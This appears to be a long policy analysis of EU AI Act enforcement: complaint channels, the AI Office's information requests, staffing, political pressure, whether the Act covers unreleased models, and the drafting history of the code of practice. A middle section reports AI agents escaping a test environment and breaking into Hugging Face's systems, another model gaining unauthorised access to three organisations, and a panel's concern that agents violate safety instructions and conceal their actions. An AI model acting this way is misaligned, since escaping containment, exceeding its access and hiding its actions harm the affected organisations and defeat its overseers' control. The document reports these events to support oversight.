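The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing a request for information, even if it proves no other breach (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It would probably ask again first. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a second request as the normal next step before a fine.

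### Who can complain, and about what

The AI Office has three channels for people who think a company is breaking the rules. Two are complaint channels, which it opened when enforcement began. The third is an older whistleblower tool, which dates from the end of November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

| Channel | Who may use it | What the report can cover | Anonymous? |
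|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the AI Office supervises | No |
| Channel for downstream providers | Companies that build AI systems on a general-purpose model | Breaches of Articles 53 to 55 by the model's provider | No |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider, including employees, contractors, shareholders and managers | Breaches by model providers, or by providers of systems that the AI Office supervises | Yes, if they wish |

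Advocacy groups can therefore complain about a chatbot but not about the model behind it, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) and a guide from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, confirm. According to PPC Land, complainants must identify themselves on both channels so that the Commission can assess whether they have standing.

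One realistic option for a group that wants to complain about a model is to find a software company that builds on the model and help it write the complaint. Under Article 89, the complaint must name a contact at the model's provider, describe the facts, identify the provisions concerned and explain why the company thinks the provider broke them. A safety group could supply most of this, but it needs a partner that is willing to antagonize its own supplier.

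The group could also become a downstream provider. The Act's definition covers anyone who puts an AI system on the market under their own name, even for free, so a non-profit that publishes a simple tool built on a commercial model seems to qualify. The AI Office might treat a tool that exists only to support a complaint as an abuse. A tool that people use, such as one that helps researchers log incidents, would be harder to dismiss.

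The whistleblower tool could probably do the most for frontier safety, because only insiders can see how a company tests an unreleased model or whether it left bad results out of a report. The Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches, but an engineer in San Francisco can't count on EU law to protect their job. Advocates could help by paying for independent legal advice in the country where the whistleblower works, and by explaining what the AI Office would need to verify a claim.

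None of the channels forces the AI Office to investigate, and the Act sets no deadline for answering a complaint about a model.

### What the AI Office has asked so far

The AI Office issued its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, had found the Office's supervision very cooperative until then. He reads the requests as a sign that the Office now expects companies to have their documentation ready.

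In an interview with Euractiv, Virkkunen said that the Commission had asked developers of the most advanced models:

- how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- how they take account of safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor a model's use after release.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the questions on security also covered whether the companies run models in environments the models can't break out of. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not questioned every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. She later confirmed that Chinese companies had also received requests.

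The AI Office separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv. These companies had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered informal questions. Euractiv's version is more likely than Reuters's report that the safety questions went to more than 30 companies, because it fits Mätzler's account that only providers of systemic-risk models got the extra questions on Article 55.

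Outsiders can't tell whether the companies answered fully. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately tell Euractiv whether they had received a request, and in October Virkkunen said only that she was assessing the responses.

The AI Office has gone furthest with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents broke into other organisations' systems during the summer. Both companies had volunteered documents about the incidents, but according to Constantin, the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. It asked for further details in November. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which it could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and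 Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

These steps are good evidence that the AI Office does not simply accept what companies volunteer. They are weaker evidence that it will take action that hurts a company, because sending questions takes little effort and is politically safe. The incidents also made headlines around the world, so the Commission would have looked negligent if it had done nothing. A case that few journalists are following would be a harder test of its willingness to act.

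### Procedural rules for systems

A draft implementing regulation from autumn 2026 sets out how the Commission would run some of its cases. The Commission would have five years to impose a fine, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a total of ten years. If a breach ended on 1 September 2026 and the AI Office took one of these steps on 1 March 2030, the deadline would become 1 March 2035. Another step in 2034 would extend the deadline again, but only to 1 September 2036.

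A long period for imposing fines helps a small regulator, because a company can't escape a fine just by answering slowly. But it does little to make the regulator act while a model is still in use.

Companies under investigation could see the Commission's file only through outside advisers, which would make it harder for a company's own staff to find out who gave evidence against it. In the Future of Life Institute's November 2026 *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, Risto Uuk and Eliška Andrš broadly support these safeguards and the time limits. They also ask for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information, and for equal treatment of the parties on procedural deadlines.

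Protecting third parties matters a great deal for independent evaluators because many depend on companies for access to models. A company that learned an evaluator had helped the AI Office could quietly decline to renew the evaluator's contract.

However, the draft covers cases about AI systems under Articles 75c and 75d, which the Digital Omnibus added, but not cases about general-purpose models under Articles 91 to 93. It would apply if the AI Office investigated a company's chatbot, but not if the Office investigated the underlying model under Article 55. Article 101 provides for separate procedural rules on fines for model providers. Advocates who care mainly about frontier models should therefore treat the draft as a precedent and ask for the same protection for third parties in the rules on models.

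### Whether the AI Office has enough people

Press reports from summer and autumn 2026 give similar figures for how many staff work on frontier model safety. Stan (2026) reported 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, McNeil (2026) reported 38 in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, and the New York Times reported about 40 in late September. The reports probably describe the same unit at slightly different times, so the unit may be growing slowly.

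Forty people cannot check every systemic-risk model themselves. If a proper test of one risk takes four people 20 business days (the code of practice's usual minimum), testing 30 models for the four compulsory risks would take 9,600 person-days (30 × 4 × 4 × 20). Forty people each working 220 days a year provide 8,800 person-days, even if they do nothing else.

The AI Office could test only some models. Testing three a year would take 960 person-days, or about 11 per cent of the unit's time. If providers knew that their next model might be one of the three, they would have a reason to report their results accurately. The staff shortage therefore explains why the Office can't supervise every provider closely, but it doesn't explain why the Office would carry out no evaluations.

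In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute said it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. It cannot fine companies or demand access to their models, so its testing relies on their cooperation. The AI Office has those legal powers but well under half as many people to use them.

The Commission has tried to make up for this with outside help. In 2025 it advertised contracts worth about €9 million for technical assistance on AI safety. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, would be the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser and support its work on testing models. Contractors can run tests, but officials have to write the legal decision and defend it in court. The tightest constraint may be a shortage of staff who can do both technical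 and legal work, and the total headcount does not show how many the Office has.

### Pressure from Washington and at home

The largest American AI companies are the most likely targets of enforcement, and the US government has opposed international AI regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation. The New York Times reported in September, as summarised in Uuk's October newsletter, that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to step up regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm if other countries didn't follow. It also found that fears about European competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation, and that staffing and budget limits had hampered enforcement.

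The Commission has other disputes with Washington to consider. For example, EU governments are discussing a digital levy, mainly on large American technology companies, as a possible source of revenue for the 2028–2034 budget. If the Commission expects a fight over the levy, it might postpone a fine on an American AI company, even if the case is strong.

The US midterm elections in November 2026 eased the pressure somewhat. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. The Financial Times reported that the EU was renewing its push for a global AI agreement. Von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules but would take time. Virkkunen is pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

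But Donald Trump is still president and can threaten tariffs without waiting for Congress, so the elections don't remove the economic risk. They do make it harder for the US government to claim that American voters oppose safety rules, which may help the Commission defend a decision in public. However, the push for a global agreement could delay enforcement if the Commission decides that fining an American company would spoil the negotiations.

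So far the pressure has not stopped the Commission from taking milder steps, such as designating ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act and questioning American AI companies. But the Commission has not yet taken a step under the AI Act that would cost an American company money or delay a product.

### What to look for by mid-2027

The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act gives a rough idea of how quickly it might enforce the AI Act. It sent X, the social network, a request for information in October 2023 and opened formal proceedings that December. It issued preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined X €120 million in December 2025. If the Commission opened an AI Act case in January 2027 and moved at the same pace, it would reach preliminary findings in August 2027 and a fine around the end of 2028. The absence of a fine by mid-2027 would therefore be weak evidence that the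 Commission won't use its powers.

A formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic would be some evidence that the Commission will use its enforcement powers, but a cautious Commission might also open one and then fail to pursue it. An evaluation of a model under Article 92 would be much stronger evidence, because it takes staff, expertise and a willingness to insist on access to the model.

Invented figures show the difference. Suppose an advocate thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the Commission is serious about enforcement. A serious Commission would have a 90 per cent chance of opening an investigation by mid-2027, and an unserious one 50 per cent. If the Commission opens an investigation, the advocate's confidence that it is serious should rise to 64 per cent. Now suppose a serious Commission would have a 50 per cent chance of carrying out an evaluation with compulsory access to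 a model, and an unserious one 10 per cent. News of such an evaluation alone should raise the advocate's confidence from 50 to 83 per cent.

Other signs would also be hard to fake:

- the Commission makes specific commitments binding on a company and publishes enough of them for outsiders to check;
- it fines a provider, or formally threatens to, for an incomplete or misleading answer;
- it investigates a company that has not signed the code, or a European one;
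- a company postpones a release or changes its testing because of the AI Office's demands;
- the safety unit grows well beyond 40 people, for instance to 60.

It would be a bad sign if the Commission closed the OpenAI and Anthropic cases with a general statement that both companies had improved, and a worse one if it never explained what happened to the August requests. By mid-2027 those requests will be almost a year old, which is long enough for the Commission to read the answers and decide whether to test a model.

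Some enforcement would stay out of public view even if the powers were working well, because a company might fix a problem after a private conversation and neither side would have a reason to announce it. Advocates could ask the AI Office to publish yearly totals of its requests, evaluations, binding commitments and closed cases, without naming companies. If the office refused, advocates would have to judge it mainly by changes in what providers do, such as giving outside evaluators more time before a model's release.

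## Whether the rules reach models before release

Most duties the Commission can enforce under Chapter V apply only once a model is placed on the EU market. Companies often use their strongest models internally long before that. Pistillo (2025), of the model-testing group Apollo Research, notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release.

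An unreleased model may run with weaker safeguards than the public version and have access to the company's code and computers. It may also help to build its successor. Suppose a company starts using a model in April and releases it in October. If the Act's duties began only on release, the Act would not require the company to report a break-in by the model in June.

### The Hugging Face incident

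In July 2026, several models that OpenAI was testing for cyberattack abilities escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company had not intended to release was responsible for most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

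The Record reported that Hugging Face had found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with its public models. The full extent of the breach emerged in August. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported that the agents had reached 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

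Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own models on 20 July and disclosed this the next day. The EU seems to have found out when the public did, since Brando Benifei later complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect 12 days after OpenAI's announcement.

An internal team at OpenAI noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the internet. After another alert on 27 June, staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. If OpenAI had been required to report near misses during testing, the AI Office could have been alerted about six weeks before the break-in.

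*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the first brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, examines the incident. It describes three conditions that researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The panel drew an immediate lesson about neglected cybersecurity practices, but it was more seriously concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal their actions. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it concluded that stopping this incident was no assurance that people could keep control of more capable agents.

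Better security can help at any stage of a model's life, but the problem with training methods starts during development, the stage a law tied to release is least able to reach.

In the same summer as OpenAI's case, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. When the EU's scientific panel met Henna Virkkunen in October, its members were concerned that many such incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

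### The argument that duties start at release

Article 2 of the Act covers companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing on the market. Under the Act's definition, a company does this when it first supplies a model to the EU market for distribution or use as part of a commercial activity, even if nobody pays. In ordinary language, a company that keeps a model to itself has not supplied it to a market.

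Two exclusions support this reading. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service. Article 3(63) defines general-purpose models to exclude those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company could therefore argue that its research model isn't legally a general-purpose model, and so can't be a systemic-risk model, however capable it is.

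Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it had escaped from a test.

The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape does not fit that definition well.

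### The argument that internal use counts

In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Andrš (2026) argues that models never released publicly may still fall under the Act. For a systemic-risk model, the Act's text supports her conclusion if five conditions hold. Pistillo's memorandum addresses most of the legal questions.

1. The model works inside an AI system. The European Commission considers that an AI agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system, because it usually has some form of interface.
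2. The company has put the system into service. The Act's definition includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose", which seems to cover a coding agent that the company's staff use in Paris.
3. The model therefore counts as placed on the market. Recital 97, in the copy by Mishcon de Reya, applies this rule when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service.
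4. The exemption for internal use does not apply. The recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".
5. The model is not solely for scientific research. Article 2(6) exempts only models that a company specifically developed and put into service for that purpose.

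The argument about the internal-use exemption is stronger because the European Commission has already accepted it. In questions and answers published in 2024, the Commission limited the exemption to models without systemic risk.

The argument that internal use amounts to placing on the market is easier to attack, because it relies on a recital, which cannot override an article. Opponents can point out that legislators included "putting into service" in Article 2 for systems but not for models. Pistillo suggests that legislators may have seen no need to include it for models, since a model in internal use is usually part of a system. He also notes that the Commission's guidelines list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. Given the recital, this example probably refers to processes that are essential to a product or affect people's rights.

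That example could also matter for distillation. If a company never sells a large model but uses it to train a smaller one that it does sell, the large model is arguably essential to the product. The company could then have separate duties for the large model.

The requirement that the company use the system "in the Union" may be the easiest to avoid. A company could let its San Francisco staff use a new model and block its staff in Paris and Dublin. Pistillo mentions that the Act also covers foreign companies if people in the EU use a system's output. But that provision concerns systems, and using a system's output in the EU does not clearly count as placing the underlying model on the market, so the duties in Article 55 might not apply.

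The boundary of "scientific research" is also unclear, because Recital 25 separates it from product-oriented research without defining either. Pistillo therefore borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals law. REACH treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year, while scaling up production counts as product research. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be scientific research, while using a model to improve the training of the next commercial model would be product research.

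Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. Some pure science is done on a huge scale, such as particle physics at CERN, and EU data protection law counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. But a general model that also writes code for the company's products can hardly have science as its sole purpose.

A company's better reply is to cite the definition of a general-purpose model. Recital 97 excludes models used before release for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, but Article 3(63) omits "sole". A company whose model did both research and ordinary work would therefore rely on the article.

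Andrš is therefore right to say only that such models may be covered. The case for coverage is good if staff in the EU use a systemic-risk model for ordinary work, and doubtful if only staff elsewhere use it. It fails if the company is still only testing the model.

### Duties that reach back from release

The rules also cover part of the period before release in a way that doesn't depend on internal use. If a company places a model on the market, it has to answer for some of what it did beforehand. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, and signatories to the code of practice agree to take appropriate measures along the "entire model lifecycle", including development before release.

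The code also lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. In its report to the AI Office, a company must describe how it has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models and, at a high level, how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months.

These rules are less useful because the full report is due when the company places the model on the market, so the AI Office may read about months of internal use only after it has ended. A company that abandons the model, or keeps it in-house permanently, might never have to send a report.

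The rules cover later versions of a model better than the first. The guidelines treat all versions from one large pre-training run as the same model, so once one version is on the market, the duties should extend to the unreleased ones.

### How the two readings apply

| Model | If duties start at release | If internal use counts |
|---|---|---|
| Never released, but staff in the EU use it as a coding agent | No duties | Duties from the first ordinary use in the EU |
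| Unreleased successor from the same pre-training run as a released model | Duties already apply, under the guidelines | Duties already apply |
| Unreleased successor from a new pre-training run | Duties from release, including for risks that arose during development | Duties from the first ordinary use in the EU |
| Still in testing, but causes damage in the EU | No duties under the Act; other laws may apply | No duties from testing alone; duties if staff in the EU already use it for other work |

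Neither reading easily settles what happens when a model causes damage during testing, so the Commission has proposed another approach. An official told Euronews anonymously that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act "becomes enforceable" if a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

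The comparison leaves a gap in the legal argument. A break-in at another company may no longer count as "testing", which would end the exclusion for testing. But Article 55 would still apply only if the provider had placed the model on the market, and a model can affect a market without anyone supplying it there.

The Commission would have a stronger case if it started with GPT-5.6 Sol. If that model, or an earlier version from the same pre-training run, was on the EU market in July, OpenAI already had to secure its infrastructure and report serious incidents. Under the code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, OpenAI's first report would have been due by 25 July.

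The internal research model is harder to bring under the Act. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but models of similar scale don't necessarily share a pre-training run. The AI Office could ask whether these two do, and whether any staff in the EU had used the research model for ordinary work. If the models don't share a run and no EU staff had used the research model this way, the model that did most of the damage would probably be outside the Act.

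OpenAI could also argue that the Commission cannot fine it for conduct that ended in July, because the power to fine model providers has applied only since 2 August. The Commission could still demand information or changes to current practice.

### Who could settle the question

The Commission could clarify its position fastest by revising its guidelines. In 2025 it took three months to go from draft to final text, so a revision begun in early 2027 could be ready by mid-year. Advocates could propose a sentence such as: "A systemic-risk model is placed on the market when its provider's staff in the Union first use it, as part of an AI system, for work other than testing that model." They could support it with a list of recent models showing how long each company used them in-house before release. They should also ask the Commission to deal with companies that keep a model away from their EU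 staff. The guidelines could do this by covering in-house work essential to a product sold in the EU, wherever the work is done, though a company would probably challenge that reading.

An enforcement decision against OpenAI or Anthropic would carry more weight because it would apply the law to real facts. But it would also take longer, with a fine coming around the end of 2028 at the pace of the Commission's case against X. A binding commitment to contain models better during tests could come much sooner, but the company could agree to it without accepting that the Act applied, so that question would remain unsettled. Outsiders could help most by giving the AI Office facts it might not otherwise get, such as records of harm to European customers or a whistleblower's account of who used the research model and for what.

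Only the EU courts can give a final interpretation of the present text. If a company challenged a decision from late 2028 and the case went to appeal, the ruling would probably come in the 2030s. An organisation that can show an interest in the result may ask to intervene. A national court could also refer the question to the Court of Justice, for example if a European customer of Hugging Face sued OpenAI. The Court of Justice would normally hear advocacy groups only if they had taken part in the national case, so they might do more by helping the claimant with technical evidence. By either route, a ruling that duties start at release would bind the Commission, which could not undo it with new guidelines.

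Parliament and the Council could remove the doubt by amending Article 2 to cover models that a company puts into service for its own use. If the amendment moved as fast as the Digital Omnibus, it would take about eight months from the Commission's proposal. Advocates could point to California's Senate Bill 53, which expressly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. The largest American companies would then find it hard to argue that such a duty is unworkable. But legislators might exempt internal use instead. Even if they only rejected the amendment, companies could cite the rejection in court as evidence that the Act was never meant to cover models they keep in-house.

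## What outside groups have changed so far, and at what cost

Advocates choosing between these venues need to know roughly how often outside groups have changed a decision. The code of practice is the best evidence, because its drafters published three drafts before the final text and explained some of the changes.

### How the drafting worked

The AI Office opened the process on 30 September 2024 with a plenary of nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs led four working groups and wrote the text. The AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence, and they could have no financial interests in the outcome. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair of the group on governance. Both now sit on the scientific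 panel.

Participants could comment on each draft in writing. They had two weeks for the first draft and four weeks, over Christmas, for the second. The chairs received 427 submissions before drafting began, then 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, found that 15 American companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. The other 350 or so organisations had to submit questions in advance and vote on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. They could not speak or write comments during meetings. Civil society got one workshop of its own after the third draft, where participants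 heard that only minor changes were still possible.

The investigation relied partly on anonymous interviews, but the drafts confirm that providers had separate workshops. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) added in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission again gave a few leading American companies privileged access in the final weeks.

The investigation also found that consultants with business ties to model providers had helped run the process. Insiders said the consultants reviewed or summarised written submissions for the drafters, but there is no evidence that they distorted any. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported on 3 June that the two groups had taken their concerns about conflicts of interest to the European Ombudswoman. The final code appeared five weeks later, so the complaint came too late to affect the text.

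### Three provisions from draft to draft

| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | "Sufficient" independent testing, as appropriate | Only for risks that meet one of two conditions | Required unless the model is sufficiently safe | Required, with two exceptions |
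| Compulsory risks | Six | Five | Four | Four |
| Assessment before internal use | Not mentioned separately | Required before internal or external deployment | Starts during development, with emphasis on market release | Full assessment before market release; lighter tests at points the company chooses |

**Outside testing.** The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) called for independent expert testing before deployment but left open when it was appropriate. The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) limited this to risks where the provider either could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market or lacked the expertise to do the assessment itself. It also introduced the exception for companies that search early and find no qualified evaluator. The drafters did not define "early" in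 the seven months of drafting that remained.

A note in the second draft explains the change. Providers feared the testing rule would become a form of pre-approval. Some respondents wanted testing to be entirely voluntary, others wanted it to be stricter and mandatory, and the chairs settled on something in between.

The third draft moved back towards stricter rules. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to exempt themselves from outside assessment, but thought the safeguards overall had become considerably weaker since the first draft.

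Companies kept trying to make outside assessment of their models optional. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the drafters to encourage it rather than require it, and only if a model posed additional risk, its provider lacked expertise and a qualified assessor was available. Under that proposal, the code would not even have encouraged a company with a strong in-house team to involve outsiders, however risky its model. The drafters rejected the proposal, one of the industry's main demands, in the final text.

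**The list of risks.** The first draft listed six systemic risks:

- cyberattacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- automated AI research;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- large-scale discrimination.

The second draft included automated research under the risk of loss of control. The third draft moved discrimination to a list of risks that companies only need to consider. Google and Microsoft had asked for the discrimination change in identical wording, according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

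In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, argued that the drafters had read the Act too narrowly by including only risks that strictly arise from high-impact capabilities. This suggests that the drafters might have removed discrimination even without lobbying, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to those capabilities and a weak model can discriminate as easily as a strong one.

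The same legal argument failed for harmful manipulation. The industry paper also proposed moving that risk to an optional list, partly because it was "not specific" to high-impact capabilities, but the drafters kept it among the four compulsory risks.

**Internal use.** The second draft required a company to assess a model before deploying it "internally or externally". This would have covered many of the months when staff use a model that the public can't yet buy. The third draft's commitment emphasized market release instead, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025) kept that emphasis. A company can choose first use by its own staff as a trigger for lighter tests, but it doesn't have to.

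None of the drafts shows who asked for this change. The chairs mentioned "challenging legal constraints" in their closing statement, and one of these was probably the doubt over whether the Act covers unreleased models. Better lobbying by safety groups might not have saved the wording.

Safety groups also had a setback on near-miss reporting. The first draft required companies to report near misses to the AI Office. The industry paper recommended limiting mandatory reporting to confirmed serious incidents, and the final text sets no deadline for reporting near misses.

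The provision on outside research after release was less contested. Few respondents had objected to it in the first draft, according to the second, and it became more favourable to researchers. The second draft suggested that researchers wait 60 days before publishing their findings, while the final text normally limits the delay to 30 business days, or about six weeks. Advocates may achieve more by seeking useful rules that companies don't mind than by fighting over rules that companies strongly oppose.

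### What each side could spend

In October 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl used the EU's transparency register to estimate that the digital industry spent €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, up from €113 million in 2023. They counted the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists. These figures cover every digital subject, from data protection to app stores. But if only 2 per cent of that lobbying time had gone to the code, the industry would have had the equivalent of about 18 people working on it full-time.

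Corporate Europe Observatory reports that civil society organisations often relied on one or two people to follow the whole process. If they worked on it full-time over nine months, that is 0.75 to 1.5 person-years per organisation. One non-profit representative said the large technology companies had more policy staff than all the civil society groups combined.

At least one safety group is well funded. The Future of Life Institute received a cryptocurrency donation in 2021 that was worth about $665 million at the time. But it works in several countries and on many other issues, so its wealth is a poor guide to how many people it can send to a working group in Brussels. Smaller groups such as Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA are probably limited by the number of staff who understand both EU law and model evaluations.

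Money may have mattered less than the companies' power to refuse to sign the code. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on whether it would sign. A voluntary code that the largest developers ignored would have embarrassed the Commission. Google eventually signed and Meta did not, so the Commission's concessions achieved only part of what it wanted. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the US government also sent the Commission a letter pushing back against the code.

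Even so, the industry did not get the code it wanted. The trade association CCIA Europe (2025) complained on the day of publication that the code still imposed a "disproportionate burden".

### Which changes advocates probably caused

Whether advocates deserve credit for a provision that survived depends on what would have happened without them.

The requirement for outside testing is the best candidate for a success by safety groups. Some stakeholders pressed for mandatory testing, according to the second draft, the third draft was stricter, and the requirement survived determined opposition. But it was also in the first draft, before anyone had commented on a text, so the chairs probably wanted it anyway. If it had a 70 per cent chance of surviving without safety groups' support and an 85 per cent chance with it (both figures are invented), the groups would together deserve credit for the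 increase of 15 percentage points, not for the whole requirement.

The voting rule for the scientific panel's alerts is a smaller but clearer example of outside influence. The change from a qualified to a simple majority matches a specific objection from the Future of Life Institute. A written submission takes days to prepare rather than months. Others may have made the same point, so it is uncertain how much credit the institute deserves.

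In other cases, advocates asked for something that officials were already preparing. In April 2026 more than 35 organisations and researchers urged the AI Office to set up the Advisory Forum, whose members had been waiting since the previous year (Statewatch, *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*). The Commission announced the Forum on 1 June, the same day it appointed the scientific panel and two months before its enforcement powers took effect. This timing suggests that the Commission was following its own timetable, though the letter may have saved a few weeks.

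Incidents were the main reason the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic when it did. It had formally questioned both companies by 9 October 2026, so the open letter that three non-profits published in November cannot have prompted the questions. Earlier advocacy may still have helped, because the code contained specific promises on security and incident reporting that the AI Office could ask about.

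Another reason not to overstate the successes is that, as the Ada Lovelace Institute observed, the third draft largely drew on companies' existing safety practices and would therefore work more as a compliance tool than as a way to raise standards. If a company already used outside testers, a rule requiring it to do so changed nothing at first. The rule helps because it prevents the company from quietly stopping when a competitor gets ahead, and requires other signatories to catch up.

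### Expert drafting against campaigning

Some advocates conclude that a few respected experts achieve more than a campaign. Thirteen people wrote the code, so persuading one of them could affect the text for every signatory. The industry also recognized the drafters' influence. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, another paper in the German lobby register, complained that "members of civil society" led the working groups, and Google told the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers.

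The dispute over discrimination seems to support the same conclusion. Rights groups sent an open letter to Henna Virkkunen, and eight current and former members of Parliament told her of their "great concern" about the weaker list of risks, but assessing discrimination remained optional. Assessing the risks that most worried safety researchers, such as loss of control, remained compulsory with much less public campaigning.

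However, experts were free to keep demanding provisions partly because other people were asking for more. The second draft's rule on testing was a compromise between providers and groups that wanted mandatory testing. If only providers had replied, the rule would have been closer to voluntary. The drafting process also came out of a political fight. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, negotiators weakened most of the binding duties on general-purpose models in December 2023 and left important safeguards to the code. If nobody had fought for those duties, there might have been no chapter for experts to write.

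The chairs' own requests to the Commission are a useful test, because they had as much expertise and access as outsiders could hope for. In July 2025 they asked for:

- regular updates to the code;
- a dedicated channel for whistleblowers;
- a quick response to the growing number of models above the compute threshold;
- 100 staff in the AI safety unit;
- a team to follow developments at the frontier;
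- more work with other countries.

The Commission has since said that it expects regular updates, and the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool. These procedures cost little. The experts did not get a new threshold, which requires a decision that governments could oppose. Hiring requires money, and in autumn 2026 the safety unit had less than half the staff the chairs wanted.

Expertise therefore seems to achieve more when someone is already drafting a text and the dispute is about wording. Pressure matters more for budgets and for decisions officials would rather postpone. The evidence is thin because it comes mainly from one code. The experts may also have won on wording partly because the Act's definition of systemic risk favoured their concerns over those of the rights groups.

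Taking part also risked making a weak code look legitimate. The press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders walked out of the drafting. Others worried about this risk but feared that the minimum standards would fall further if they left. It's impossible to tell from the final text who was right. A group that stays can at least reduce the risk by publishing its objections, as several did.

### The seats now open

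The Advisory Forum is the only formal body in which civil society has a mandate to advise the AI Office and the AI Board, according to the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026). The Commission chose 174 members from more than 700 applications. Five public and standards bodies, including the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and CEN, have permanent seats.

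Only 36 of the Forum's 174 members represent organisations registered as non-profits. If the Forum decided something by a simple majority of all members, the non-profits would need 52 more votes from companies, academics and others to reach the required 88. They could get those votes more easily for a narrow technical proposal than for a call for heavier duties.

The Forum held its first meeting on 19 June 2026. The Commission took nine months to select the Forum's members, so they missed the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus. At the second meeting, on 16 November, the Forum adopted its rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs to two-year terms. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe represents non-commercial views, and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese company Starkdata represents commercial ones, Uuk reports.

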